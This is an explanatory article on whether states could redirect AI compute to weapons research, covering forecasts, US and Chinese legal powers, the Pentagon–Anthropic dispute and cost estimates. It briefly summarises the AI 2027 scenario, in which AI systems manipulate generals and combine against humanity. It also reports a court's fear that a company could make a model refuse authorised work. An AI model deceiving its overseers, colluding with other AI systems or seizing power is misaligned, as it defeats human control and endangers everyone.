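# Turning AI Research Capacity to Weapons Development

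## What it means to turn AI research capacity to weapons

AI research capacity is the research work that a state or company can get from its computing power, its AI models and the people who direct them. AI companies use theirs mainly to serve customers and build better models. A government could instead use this capacity to develop weapons, including missiles, drones, software for breaking into computer systems, and tools for swaying whole populations. Some analysts argue that a state that did this on a large enough scale could leave its adversaries helpless within months or years. The argument has serious critics, and its best-known versions depend on AI systems that do not exist yet.

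### Compute, models and automated researchers

Compute is the computing power of AI chips, which need data centres and a great deal of electricity to run. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ of them. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, roughly estimates that the United States has more than five million AI processors, enough to produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written.

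These chips do two jobs, training and inference. Training builds a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, over a vast number of examples and trials. Inference runs the finished model to get answers, and an owner with enough chips can run thousands of copies at once. A weapons programme would mostly run models, since capable ones already exist, though it might also train special ones on secret data. The same capacity yields different amounts of working compute in the two jobs. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of competition between states in which each government sets the split, counts a unit of capacity as 0.8 units of working compute in training and only 0.4 in inference.

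A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, so which models qualify changes as AI improves. An automated researcher is an AI agent that does research tasks from start to finish with little human help. It chooses an experiment, writes the code, runs it and decides what to try next. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has named an automated AI researcher by March 2028 as an internal goal, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group behind *AI 2027*, cites preliminary results in which Anthropic's model Opus 5 already matches human experts at "research taste", the ability to choose what to study, on tasks with checkable answers.

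### Redirected compute

Redirected compute is compute that a state chooses to reassign from civilian or general research to weapons development. The chips can stay where they are, but the work they do and who gets the results both change.

The harm from moving compute to weapons research depends on which work loses it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) divides an AI company's compute among serving customers, research to make models more capable, and research to make them safer. If a government takes from the customers' share, it interrupts paid services that businesses depend on. If it takes from capability research, it slows the next generation of models, which its weapons scientists would also have wanted. Taking from safety research cuts the work that keeps the models under control, even though it may seem the least harmful choice.

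Redirected compute is used to help develop a weapon, before the weapon exists. People often confuse this with the use of AI in combat, such as software that picks out targets or a drone that steers itself. Grossman (2026), a data scientist at the University of Chicago, describes militaries as racing to deploy this kind of combat AI. Brandon Williams, who heads the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear warheads, insists on a similar distinction in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026). He says AI may help design and build warheads, but only the President may decide to use them. The distinction is less clear in the technology than in the law. Pruet and colleagues observe that general models are taking over functions that once needed specialised ones, so the model that helps design a drone may one day help fly it.

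Redirecting compute to weapons research is also different from buying more weapons. A government that orders another ten thousand drones of an existing type gets more of a weapon its enemy already knows roughly how to fight. The same government redirects compute when it takes a data centre that spent last month on drug discovery and uses it to develop a drone that can fly through jamming. If the work succeeds, the government must still order the new drone and have it built.

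By this definition, little of what governments have made public so far counts as redirection. The clearest examples involve computers that weapons laboratories already owned. In a letter to the leaders of Congress, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), pointed to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which ran OpenAI's then-frontier o3 model on its Venado supercomputer for national security research. Lehane called this an exception and asked for "strategic compute", a standing supply of chips and data centres under government control, comparing it to the national petroleum reserve. OpenAI would presumably supply models to run on it. Such a reserve would reduce a state's need to take anyone else's machines in a crisis. Without one, the state would have to worry about delay. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring this delay as Compute Mobilization Latency, the time from a decision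 to use compute for a national purpose until the capacity is running.

### Kinetic weapons, cyber weapons and influence

The nearest public example of AI at work on a kinetic weapon, meaning one that does physical damage, is Aires Tide, a test vehicle that measures the conditions a nuclear weapon would encounter on the way to its target. Scientists at the US weapons laboratories designed it with a commercial frontier model on classified computers cut off from outside networks, then made it with 3D printing. They dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over Utah in May 2026. NNSA (2026) reported that it was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than by traditional manufacturing. These are the agency's figures for its own project, they cover the printing as well as the AI, and they are for a measuring instrument, which is very different from a warhead.

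A cyber weapon is software, or a method, for breaking into, spying on or disabling computer systems. Researching one is nearly the same as producing it, since no factory is needed. Lehane told Congress in a letter that OpenAI had seen a sharp jump, from one model generation to the next, in the ability of frontier systems both to threaten critical infrastructure and to defend it. *AI 2027* describes a fictional model in early 2027 that is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but whose owners can run thousands of copies in parallel.

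An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a population believes or does, often with its source hidden. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, Chinese and Russian propaganda bots try for years to turn Americans against AI, and help inflame a public backlash when a damaging memo leaks. Pruet and colleagues list AI's future ability to forecast and shape human behaviour as one of the main technical uncertainties.

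### Where the idea comes from

The most influential statement of the idea is *Situational Awareness*, an essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner expects AI to automate AI research first, and then superintelligence to follow quickly, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Whoever has superintelligence would then command billions of automated scientists and engineers. If these worked on military research, they could make decades of progress in a few years, and a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would matter as much as a lead of 20 or 30 years does now.

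Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate the value of such a lead. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The US-led coalition, with better sensors, guided munitions and early stealth aircraft, beat it in a ground war of 100 hours. Aschenbrenner puts coalition losses at 292 dead and 31 tanks, and Iraqi losses at 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. The war is a fair example of what superior weapons can do once an army has them, though Iraq had no nuclear weapons. But the coalition fought with equipment it had already built and crews it had already trained, so the war doesn't show how quickly a lead in the laboratory becomes a lead in the field.

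Aschenbrenner responds to the nuclear objection by arguing that better sensors could find the quietest submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or "the many frictions that could slow things down", but says it is clear that older militaries would still be outclassed within years. He does not expect the United States to hold the lead by default, because he thinks China could build power stations and data centres faster and steal the algorithms or finished models from poorly guarded American companies.

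*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, describes a similar future month by month. In mid-2026 the Chinese government begins to merge its AI companies' research, and it soon devotes almost half the country's AI compute to a single effort. By August 2027 American officials fear that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence and that a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" in cyberspace. They draw up a plan to seize the data centres of lagging US companies under the 1950 Defense Production Act and give them to the leading company. That company's share of the world's AI compute would rise from 20 to 50 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for its Chinese rival.

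That plan is meant to speed up AI research, with weapons coming afterwards. In the darker of the scenario's two endings, AI systems in both countries persuade the generals in 2028 that the other side is building terrifying new arms, and by 2029 both sides have insect-sized drones and new missile interceptors. The two states agree to stop, but the AI systems on each side use the agreement to combine against humanity, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone. *AI 2027* still maintains in its summary that the leading country will "by default" gain a decisive technological and military advantage, although in this ending no human government gets to use it.

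Both works are forecasts. Kokotajlo and colleagues say of theirs that "much of this is guesswork". Their later review, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, judges that progress has been roughly 70 to 90 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted, and that China has not centralised AI as the scenario expected. The Irish Examiner reported in January 2026 that they had postponed their forecast dates to the early 2030s for AI that codes on its own and to 2034 for superintelligence. A few months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. A state planning a weapons programme around these dates would have had to revise its plan twice in half a year.

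*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this family of views the dominance doctrine, which holds that the first to build sufficiently advanced AI can easily neutralise everyone else's defences. The paper also describes two rival doctrines. Those who expect AI to cause human extinction mostly accept that it will advance that quickly and become that powerful, but deny that any state would stay in control of it. Others expect AI to replace a great deal of human work without producing any weapon that lets one country defeat all the others. So people can reject the dominance doctrine either because they think it understates how extreme the effects of AI will be or because they think it exaggerates them.

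### The argument in five premises

Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo's group both start from superintelligence. A state could redirect compute well before that, with the models it has, and the claim that this would bring a decisive advantage rests on five premises:

1. A state can take command of the compute. Private companies own much of it, so the government needs legal power over them, their cooperation, or some of each.
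2. The compute can do research work. A flood of text is not enough; the output has to solve problems that weapons scientists actually have.
3. That work yields usable weapons much sooner than ordinary development would. A weapon is usable when forces can operate it, which may be years after the design is finished.
4. The resulting lead is decisive even against nuclear powers, meaning large enough for one state to impose its will on all others at acceptable cost.
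5. Rivals neither match the lead nor stop it in time, whether by research of their own, theft, countermeasures, sabotage or attack.

Critics have similarly identified the assumptions behind a related argument, that the United States should race to build superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds four, including that very powerful AI is feasible soon and that some other country is racing too. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) holds that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage only if it caused an extremely rapid leap in military capability and undermined a nuclear power's threat to retaliate. If the technology spread gradually through economies, as in the Industrial Revolution, the country that led in developing it would not necessarily gain such an advantage.

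An example shows why the conclusion needs every premise. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before, so that the next ten years bring a century of progress. Suppose a state redirects its compute toward this goal because it wants to find a rival's missile submarines. If the companies that own the chips tie the order up in court, the work never begins. If the models only rearrange what sonar engineers already know, the state has spent a fortune without learning anything new. If the models produce a brilliant sensor in three months, the navy may still need twelve years to manufacture it and lay it across an ocean. Even a finished network that tracks every submarine leaves the rival's land-based missiles, and a few dozen of those could destroy the attacker's cities. And if the rival steals the design, or learns to fool the sensors within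 a year, the state loses its advantage before it can use it.

A reader can therefore find each of the five premises likely and still reasonably think the conclusion is unlikely, because the probabilities multiply. If, for illustration, each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true given that the ones before it are, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is about 59 per cent.

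Specialists disagree most openly about the last two. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and others' view that espionage would make any lead short-lived. The paper also points out that the argument matters even if it is wrong, because a government that fears a disarming first strike may be quick to use its own weapons in a crisis.

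## Whether a state can take command of research compute

### Who owns the compute

Private companies own most American compute. In 2025 the Energy Department's three largest supercomputers, El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, together had about 146,000 AI chips, or roughly 3 per cent of the five million that Pruet and colleagues estimate for the whole country. The comparison is rough because the chips differ a good deal in speed and the intelligence agencies do not publish what they own.

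Spending shows a similar shift. In 2016 the United States spent $78.1 billion on defence research and development, more than seven times as much as all the other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, combined. Pruet and colleagues put the defence department's research, development and testing budget at about $140 billion in 2025. Private American investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, and the largest cloud companies were spending several times that on AI infrastructure in 2025. These figures measure different things, because the defence budget pays for testing ships and aircraft, while the private money pays for data centres that mostly serve ordinary customers. But a government that used to pay for the best research machines now has to get much of this capacity from others.

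The government doesn't need all five million chips. Five per cent of them would be 250,000, more than the three supercomputers have together. At an illustrative price of three dollars per chip per hour, renting that many for a year would cost about $6.6 billion, less than 5 per cent of the defence research budget. Finding the money would probably be easier than finding chips that nobody else has booked and owners who accept the government's terms.

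### Size and speed

Pruet and colleagues propose two measures of what a country could do with its compute. National Inference Compute is the rate at which the country can keep producing model output of a given quality, measured, for example, in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Compute Mobilization Latency is the delay, described earlier, before a government can use compute for a national purpose. This delay matters because a country with a great deal of compute scattered among private owners may still get little help from it in a crisis if an adversary has connected its own compute more closely to its military and intelligence services.

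Suppose Northland's data centres can produce 10 trillion tokens a day and Southland's only 3 trillion, with models of equal quality. Northland's chips belong to twenty companies that have customers to serve and can challenge the government in court, so the government needs 180 days to move a fifth of this capacity, 2 trillion tokens a day, to weapons work. Southland's government has rehearsed this, and it moves half of its capacity, 1.5 trillion tokens a day, in 14 days.

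By the time Northland's programme starts, Southland's has produced 1.5 × (180 − 14) = 249 trillion tokens. Northland catches up in total output on the day *t* when

2(*t* − 180) = 1.5(*t* − 14),

which is day 678, almost two years after both governments gave the order. If Northland had moved half of its compute instead of a fifth, it would have caught up around day 251. In a crisis that lasts a few months, Southland is ahead either way. In a competition that lasts five years, its head start hardly matters. The calculation assumes that a token is worth the same in both countries and that more tokens mean more research, which is a large assumption.

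### Buying compute

The simplest way for the American government to get compute is to pay for it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). (The Pentagon is the US defence department, which the government has called the Department of War since September 2025.) The contract equals about a seventh of one per cent of the Pentagon's research budget, so the Pentagon could afford many more like it. But a company that earns most of its income from other customers can also afford to lose a contract of that size.

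Even if the owner of the compute is willing to sell, the Pentagon may have to wait for Congress. The temporary spending law that funds the government until 11 December 2026 bars the Pentagon from using that money to start any project that had no funding in the previous fiscal year, as GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* explains. A large new programme to move compute to weapons research would therefore have needed either its own vote in Congress or an existing budget line broad enough to cover it. Governments often find such a line in an emergency, but looking for one adds to the delay.

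### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, is the law American officials would most likely use against an unwilling seller. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), a guide for members of Congress, describes the law's three surviving parts. Title I lets the President make companies accept federal contracts for materials and services and put them ahead of other work. Title III pays for new production through loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII includes the power to arrange voluntary agreements with industry. To use Title I, the President must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

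Title I applies fairly well to rented chip time. Cloud companies already sell it as a service, and a priority order would put the government ahead of other customers. Title I is harder to apply to the chips that an AI company keeps for its own research. Under the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders, a supplier may refuse an order for something it produces only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. A company that rents out some of its chips and does research on the rest could dispute how far this exception extends.

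Models are harder still, because the same rules let a supplier refuse an order for an item it does not supply. If a company sells a model only with limits on its use, it can argue that a version without the limits is a different product. The government can answer that it wants the same product on different terms. This question is largely untested in court. Title I also contains a broader power to allocate materials, services and facilities. Using that power might avoid some of these objections, but presidents have rarely done so.

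The Act would probably not support the seizures of data centres in *AI 2027*, because Congress let the Act's general power of seizure lapse in 1953. A year earlier, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during a war. An American government that wanted to own the chips, rather than just have its orders filled first, would probably need a new law.

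The Act is in force in early December 2026, but most of its powers are due to expire within days. Those powers lapsed on 30 September 2025, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, and Congress later revived them. A law of December 2025 moved their expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. The temporary spending law in the Congressional Record (2026) moved it again, to 11 December. A few provisions never expire, including the one for voluntary agreements and one that protects companies from being sued for obeying an order under the Act.

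Congress may also narrow the Act. A bill that a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026 would extend the Act until 2031, but would allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The President could not then issue these orders simply because another country's AI was advancing quickly, unless he first declared a national emergency, which presidents do fairly often.

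Recent presidents have used the Act mostly for other things. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* reports a memorandum of 11 June 2026 on munitions and supply chains, in which President Trump found that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense". The use closest to compute was an October 2023 order in which President Biden relied on the Act to make AI companies report their largest training runs, though not to hand over their chips. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

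### The Genesis Mission and NSPM-11

The government can also make better use of the computers it already has. In November 2025 President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which told the Energy Department to join its supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories into one research platform. The order gave the department 270 days to give a first demonstration of the platform on at least one scientific problem. Companies take part by agreement, and by the end of 2025, 24 organisations had signed up, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips.

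Genesis is mainly a programme for science and energy, but the Energy Department also runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Its secretary oversees the supercomputers, the weapons scientists and a large workforce with security clearances. The department could move computer time from fusion research to warheads without a company's agreement or a court's approval, so the switch could happen very quickly. The amount of compute would be small by commercial standards, even with the machines the department has planned. One of these, Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory, is to have 100,000 Nvidia chips, about 2 per cent of the American total.

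In June 2026 Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which covers a compute roadmap in section 4(b) and Genesis in section 4(d). A roadmap could cut the delay considerably if it settled in advance which data centres the government would use, who would pay and which staff already had clearance. It would not give the government new power over the data centres' owners, because a presidential memorandum directs federal agencies and cannot amend the Defense Production Act.

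### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The nearest thing so far to a test of compulsion came in early 2026, when the Pentagon tried to force Anthropic to change its contract terms. Anthropic had loosened its rules for national security customers, but its contracts still barred them from using Claude to conduct mass spying on Americans or wage "lethal autonomous warfare". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses the appeal court's opinion to reconstruct what followed.

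Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept. The Pentagon threatened either to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would shut Claude out of military work, or to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude on the government's terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal as soon as practical and within 180 days.

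Anthropic feared that the Pentagon might use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or to run armed drones without human control. The Pentagon wanted the law to be the only limit on how it used a tool it had paid for, and it feared that a company might act on its objections. Judge Gregory Katsas of the federal appeals court in Washington accepted that fear as reasonable, writing that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press).

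The two threats are hard to reconcile. To use Title I of the Act, the President would have had to find Claude essential to national defence, while the Pentagon had to find it a danger to national defence in order to exclude it. A government could perhaps believe both if it thought the model was valuable and the company unreliable. But compulsion then seems a poor remedy, because an unreliable company working under orders has even more reason to do the work badly. The Pentagon chose exclusion, and nobody found out whether the Act could have been applied to a model.

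The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" and said that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. On 25 September the Washington appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other, which rests on a 2018 law about the security of government purchasing. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (CCIA, 2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain about their position.

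On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors with no need to show hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* highlights the most far-reaching claim, that any American company could now be punished for refusing a Pentagon demand. The petition was apparently still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which that court reversed rulings that had favoured the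 executive.

The evidence for the first premise is mixed so far. The Pentagon punished a company that refused, and one of two courts let the punishment stand. But the Pentagon did not get Claude on its own terms, and it took no compute. The punishment may still work on other companies, which can now see the consequences of refusing, and it would work better on a firm that depended on military sales. The government also had other suppliers; Los Alamos, for example, had already run an OpenAI model on its own supercomputer. A president who needed one company's model because it was far better than the rest would be in a weaker position.

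The dispute is also limited evidence about latency. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed on 2 September, and Huamani described the removal as still going on when the court ruled on 25 September. Lawsuits may account for some of the delay, but a department that needs more than six months to remove one company's software from its systems will probably not move a large part of the country's compute into them in a few weeks.

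### China's powers over compute

China's government has stronger legal powers to take over compute than America's does, but the compute available to it is less advanced. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows the state to requisition civilian equipment and facilities once it has declared a mobilisation, and owners must hand them over in return for compensation. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies and citizens to assist the intelligence services. A Chinese AI company could not realistically fight an order under these laws through two courts for most of a year.

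In peacetime the Chinese government relies on military-civil fusion, a policy of making civilian research, companies and infrastructure useful to the armed forces. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. Much of it consists of contracts, grants and joint laboratories, which the United States has too. Officials have had to push it for years because army purchasing offices and private firms did not naturally work together. Foreign accounts sometimes wrongly treat the policy as proof that every Chinese technology company works for the army.

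The state has also been building a national computing network. Its East Data, West Computing programme, which began in 2022, links data centres in eight regional hubs so that users in the crowded east can run work on machines in the west, where land and power are cheaper. The network could shorten mobilisation because officials would already know where the chips are and how to send work to them. The quality of those chips is less certain. In March 2025 *MIT Technology Review* cited Chinese press reports that up to 80 per cent of newly built computing capacity was idle. The government could take over idle machines without upsetting customers, but many were idle because they were badly sited or unsuitable for the work AI companies wanted to do.

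American export controls make the shortage worse. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, although it has changed the rules several times. Chinese manufacturers cannot yet fully replace those chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, to use chips from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. DeepSeek tried to train its next model on them, had persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia's chips for training. In September 2025 the newspaper reported that China's internet regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

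These cases are good evidence that the state can influence which chips private companies use, even when this slows them down, but much weaker evidence that it decides what research they do. China has not merged its companies' AI research as *AI 2027* expected, though it could still do so quickly if its leaders thought a war was close. On Pruet and colleagues' two measures, I would put China behind on National Inference Compute and probably ahead on latency, but outsiders have no good way to check the latency judgement before a crisis.

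### Secrets, customers and staff

Legal control of a data centre does not make it ready for weapons research. Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well institutions absorb it, and compared the problem to serving a feast to someone whose jaw is wired shut.

Much of the difficulty in taking over commercial compute comes from secrecy. Nuclear and missile research uses classified data, which the government can't put in a commercial data centre that is connected to the internet and shared by thousands of customers. It would have to cut the building off from outside networks, control who enters, inspect the equipment and replace every worker who has no clearance. The laboratory scientists who designed the Aires Tide test vehicle avoided this by running a commercial model on classified computers they already had.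 Those sites also have limits, including their electricity supply. The temporary spending law of September 2026 includes an exception to save a contract for more electrical power at Los Alamos, as the Congressional Record shows.

How soon a state could use redirected compute for weapons research depends on the weapon. Researchers looking for flaws in widely used commercial software need little secret information and could start in an ordinary data centre on the first day, but researchers improving a warhead need too much of it to do the same. A state that redirected compute in a hurry would therefore probably get its cyber research running months before its nuclear research.

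People also need security clearances. Background checks can take months, and foreign citizens, who make up a large share of the researchers at American AI companies, are generally not eligible. The government could use its own scientists instead, but they know less about how to get good work out of the newest models and are already assigned to other work.

The Defense Production Act protects a company from lawsuits when it delays other orders to fill the government's, but it does not stop customers from leaving. Hospitals, banks, software firms and other parts of the government that had built their work around a model would lose it with little warning. The companies also pay for new data centres partly with revenue from these customers, so a long interruption would make future ones harder to finance.

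Finally, staff can refuse. The Act's priority powers exclude contracts of employment, so the President can use them to order a company to do a job but not to order an engineer to stay and do it. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. Maven went ahead because several other companies could analyse video, and the Pentagon gave them the work. Replacing a company that builds frontier models would probably be harder, because very few can build one.

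## How computing power becomes research work

A state that controls a data centre still has to turn its computing power into research its weapons scientists can use. The chips run a model, which writes text one token at a time. An agent is a copy of the model with a task and some tools, such as a code editor or a simulation program. It uses those tokens to attempt a problem, and a person or another program then checks whether the attempt works. The second premise holds only if enough attempts pass and faulty ones are hard to get past the check.

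### From chips to agents

The number of agents a large cluster could run is easier to estimate than the value of their work. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceX's AI division, is one of the largest AI data centres in the world. In September 2026 Elon Musk said it was running 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and 440,000 of the newer GB300s, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心*, 2026). He planned to add 660,000 more by the end of the year, but the estimate here uses only the 550,000 already running.

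Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, has estimated how fast such chips can generate text. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) considers a scenario in which all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 run Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model that anyone can download. Epoch AI corrected its theoretical figures against 111 real test runs of a near-identical model. Total output depends heavily on how much text each agent keeps in view. For every new token, the chips have to read back a stored record of what the agent has read and written so far, and fewer agents can share the same chips as that record grows. Increasing its length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens cuts total output by a factor of 40.

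Colossus 2 has about 16 per cent as many chips as that worldwide total, so it should produce about 16 per cent as much output.

| Text each agent keeps in view | Output of all 3.4 million chips | Output of Colossus 2 | Agents at 35 tokens a second each | Agents if the model costs four times as much to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens a second | 3.2 billion | 92 million | 23 million |
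| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 970 million | 28 million | 7 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 81 million | 2.3 million | 580,000 |

Epoch AI treats 35 tokens a second as the slowest speed most users will accept, and several commercial models run at about that rate. The last column adjusts for Kimi K2.6 being smaller than the best American models. In May 2026, the price per token of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 7.5 times that of Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that about half of OpenAI's price was profit, which would make GPT-5.5 roughly four times as expensive to run.

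A research agent needs papers, code and test results in view, so the bottom row is the most realistic. It gives nearly 600,000 agents running at once, but the true number could easily be ten times higher or lower. The frontier models of December 2026 may be larger than GPT-5.5, which would reduce the number of agents. Agents also spend time waiting for simulations to finish, which frees chips for other agents, but the simulations need chips too. Any estimate will soon be out of date, because the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

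These agents are not equivalent to 600,000 scientists. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* suggests a way to convert tokens into human work. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. At the rate in the bottom right of the table, Colossus 2 would write about 1.7 trillion tokens a day, equivalent to between 220,000 and 2.2 million human workdays. The conversion works only for tasks the models can do, and it is very uncertain. When Epoch AI applied similar reasoning to the whole of OpenAI in 2025, it got 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

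A state's gain from adding agents is also limited. If an experiment takes a week and the next one depends on its result, a hundred thousand extra agents can run other experiments during that week but can't shorten it. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect copies of automated researchers to work in parallel around the clock as long as there is compute to run them. They also expect compute shortages and the difficulty of fitting AI into real organisations to reduce the gain.

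### Many cheap attempts

The best argument for using compute this way comes from Los Alamos. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, consider problems that need experts from several fields but have answers that are cheap to check. Their examples include breaking codes and finding new ways to identify undersea vehicles. (Pruet is also the lead author of the OpenAI paper that proposed National Inference Compute.)

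Generous and colleagues imagine half a dozen mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, looking for a faster way to factor large numbers, which would break some widely used codes. A very efficient team might have one promising idea a year, costing about a million dollars. An AI system could generate and test a thousand algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars, an approach they call "scientific strip-mining". Most of the algorithms will be useless, but that hardly matters if a computer can reject them for almost no money.

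The argument depends on the verification cost, meaning what it costs to find out whether a proposed solution works. Let *H* be the cost of a human team's idea and *p* its chance of success. Let *A* be the cost of an AI attempt and *q* its chance of success, and let *V* be the cost of checking either one. On average the state spends (*H* + *V*)/*p* for each success by people and (*A* + *V*)/*q* for each success by AI. The two are equal when

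*q*/*p* = (*A* + *V*)/(*H* + *V*).

If *H* is $1 million, *A* is $0.30 and checks add no cost, the AI breaks even when its chance of success is about one three-millionth of the human's. This advantage shrinks quickly as checks become more expensive.

| Cost of each check | Chance of success the AI needs, compared with the human team's |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3,300,000 |
| $100 | 1/10,000 |
| $10,000 | 1/100 |
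| $1 million | 1/2 |

Suppose a human idea has a 10 per cent chance of working and an AI attempt has a one in 100,000 chance. If checking whether each one works is free, a success costs $10 million with human researchers and $30,000 with AI. If each check costs $10,000, the human figure barely changes, but the AI figure rises to about $1 billion because each success takes about 100,000 checks. A weapons programme that has to build and fire every candidate will usually be in the second situation, where checks are expensive.

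The programme can lower its costs by screening designs with a cheap simulation before real tests. Suppose the simulation costs $10 a run, rejects 9,999 of every 10,000 bad designs and keeps all the good ones. The programme then spends about $1 million on 100,000 attempts and simulations, and $110,000 on real tests of the eleven or so designs that survive. This again makes it far cheaper than the human team. But the whole saving depends on the simulation's accuracy, and simulations are least reliable for designs unlike anything engineers have built before, which are the ones a state would most want to find.

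The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. If they are, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, and 300,000 attempts, each with a one in 100,000 chance of success, would give a 95 per cent chance for $90,000. Copies of one model aren't independent, because they learned from the same text and so tend to produce the same ideas and miss the same solutions.

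If there is a 70 per cent chance that the solution depends on an idea the model will never produce, no number of attempts can raise the chance of success above 30 per cent. After 300,000 failures, the chance that the model can find the solution has fallen to about 2 per cent, and the state should stop paying for more attempts. The state can reduce this problem by using different models and giving them different starting points. Generous and colleagues believe that systems of agents can explore a wider range of concepts than a small human team, which is plausible because no such team has read the literature of every field. They recommend that the United States try running 100,000 agents on a supercomputer, but admit that no theory predicts what the agents would find.

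### What AI research has produced

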